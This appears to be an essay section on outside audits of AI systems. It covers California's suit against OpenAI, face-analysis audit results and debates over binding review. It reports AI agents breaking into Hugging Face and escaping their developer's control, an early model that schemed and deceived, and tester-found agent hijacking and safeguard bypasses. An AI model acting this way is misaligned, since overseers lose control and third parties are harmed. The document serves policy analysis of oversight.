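### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's law against unfair competition. Both claims rest on general laws, so the state can bring them without a requirement for an AI audit.

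*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) lists monitoring, secure test environments and a penalty of $2,500 per violation among the remedies. The state alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so an order to change how it tests models would matter far more.

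The suit also concerns access to evidence. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a company refuses an evaluator's request for material, the evaluator can only report the refusal, whereas a state that sues can ask a judge to order the company to hand the material over.

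OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and openly to address the problem since July, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI company has identified. The suit's claims remain allegations. OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on the day of the suit, but it had been finalising them since at least October 9, so the suit can't have been their original cause.

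Bonta also calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive. If courts accept this kind of claim, voluntary commitments could gain some legal force, since a company that publicly promised an outside audit and then ignored the result might face a similar accusation. But companies would then have a reason to make vaguer promises. Courts also usually act late, and California sued four months after the attack.

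### Has outside review changed decisions?

The best-known evidence comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, and named three companies whose products did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested those companies' products with the same photographs and added products from two companies that the first study hadn't named.

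| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Companies update their products anyway, so some improvement might have happened without the audit. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that the whole industry hadn't solved the problem in the meantime. But those two companies are a small comparison group, and nobody had measured them before. I think the audit probably caused much of the improvement, though the data can't show how much.

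Later work found limits to that kind of success. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned that a company may fix only the task and the groups that an audit measures. Dooley and colleagues (2022) tested how well commercial and academic systems find faces in distorted images. The commercial systems were always at least as biased as an academic one, with worse results for older people and for people who look masculine. *Gender Shades* had tested a different task, and its public audit of one fault had not led companies to remove similar faults elsewhere.

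The face-analysis auditors had advantages that evaluators of private models lack. They could buy access to the products, publish without permission and repeat the test. The companies could also fix the fault without giving up the product.

In several recent cases, language model developers acted on what outside reviewers found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two flaws that a US government testing centre found in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the systems the agent was using, and this worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way around its safeguards, which led it to rebuild part of their design. Both developers' own accounts credit the outside testers, and the flaws would probably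 have lasted longer without them. OpenAI also changed its testing of gpt-oss before release in response to outside reviewers.

Claude Opus 4 is a less clear case of a review stopping a release. Apollo Research tested an early version in 2025, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version. The version Apollo tested was unfinished, and Anthropic had independently found some of its problems, so Anthropic probably would not have released that version even if Apollo had found nothing.

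I know of no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an outside evaluator's finding alone stopped a major release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but Reuters attributed the decision to the company's internal tests. Anthropic went ahead with its next model days after METR's finding about its early-warning threshold. Outside findings have led to quick repairs, but little so far suggests that they can make a developer give up something valuable. Confidential cases may exist, and a developer that expects a bad review may hold a model back before any outsider sees it.

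### Should a bad review be binding?

The argument for binding review is that developers gain from a release while other people bear much of the risk. A developer may reasonably disagree with an evaluator, but it shouldn't be the only judge of that disagreement. The factory audits in Gujarat partly support this, since pollution fell mainly where the regulator was likely to act on an honest report.

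Critics worry that binding audits will turn into box-ticking, because a company that must pass a test to release its model will work on passing the test. Rules written in 2026 may also miss what models can do in 2027. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of fixing technical standards in law. This should help the rules keep up, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe, and a company would then want to hire the more optimistic one. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which would at least show how serious this problem is.

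Delaying a release can keep a useful model from people or leave them using a less safe version. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this delay by requiring continuing assessment instead of the assessor's approval before each release. Reviewers can also start while a company is using a model internally, often months before the public gets it. But without approval before release, people may already be using a model when the assessor finds a fault. If the model's weights have been published, nobody can recall them, so a review after release is too late.

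An auditor that approves a model might face claims far larger than its fees if the model later causes a disaster, and one that publishes a harsh report might be sued by a developer whose share price has fallen. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will therefore avoid the riskiest systems, and propose carefully limited legal protection for those who follow good practice.

The FRONTIER Act protects licensed assessors from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. As I read that clause, it doesn't protect an assessor from a developer that sues over a harsh report, because no catastrophe has happened. An assessor worried about lawsuits would then have more to fear from being too strict than too lenient. A better clause would also protect honest criticism and leave some penalty for careless approval, such as loss of the licence.

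The shortage of auditors is harder to fix by rewording the bill. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that a few licensed assessors could become a bottleneck that favours companies rich enough to wait. This objection is weaker against the bill as written than against a version that covered everyone, because the strictest duties apply only to companies that are already very rich. But the largest developers would all need an assessor at about the same time, and each assessment needs specialists in several fields. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and training for academics, who already have many of the skills, though neither would produce experienced auditors immediately.

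Some members of Congress would rather have the government do the reviews. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that private audits alone aren't enough and wants mandatory government review. A public agency doesn't need a developer's repeat business, and it can more easily get access to classified evidence about weapons. It would still have to recruit from the same small group of experts as private auditors, usually at lower salaries.

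Lawmakers could start by requiring automatic suspension for findings that need few experts and leave little room for argument. For example, an assessor can establish fairly quickly that a company switched off a monitor it had promised to run, or refused to provide records. The affected use would then be suspended until the company fixed the problem. For disputed judgements about a model's intentions or future abilities, a public written response and a regulator's decision would be more reasonable than an automatic ban.

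The law would also have to specify what happens when a developer can't find a qualified assessor. If the developer must wait, a shortage of assessors would block the release. If it may release without one, as under the EU's Code, it has less reason to offer terms that an assessor would accept. One compromise is to allow release to a small number of users and require the developer to publish the fee, time and access it offered each assessor who declined.
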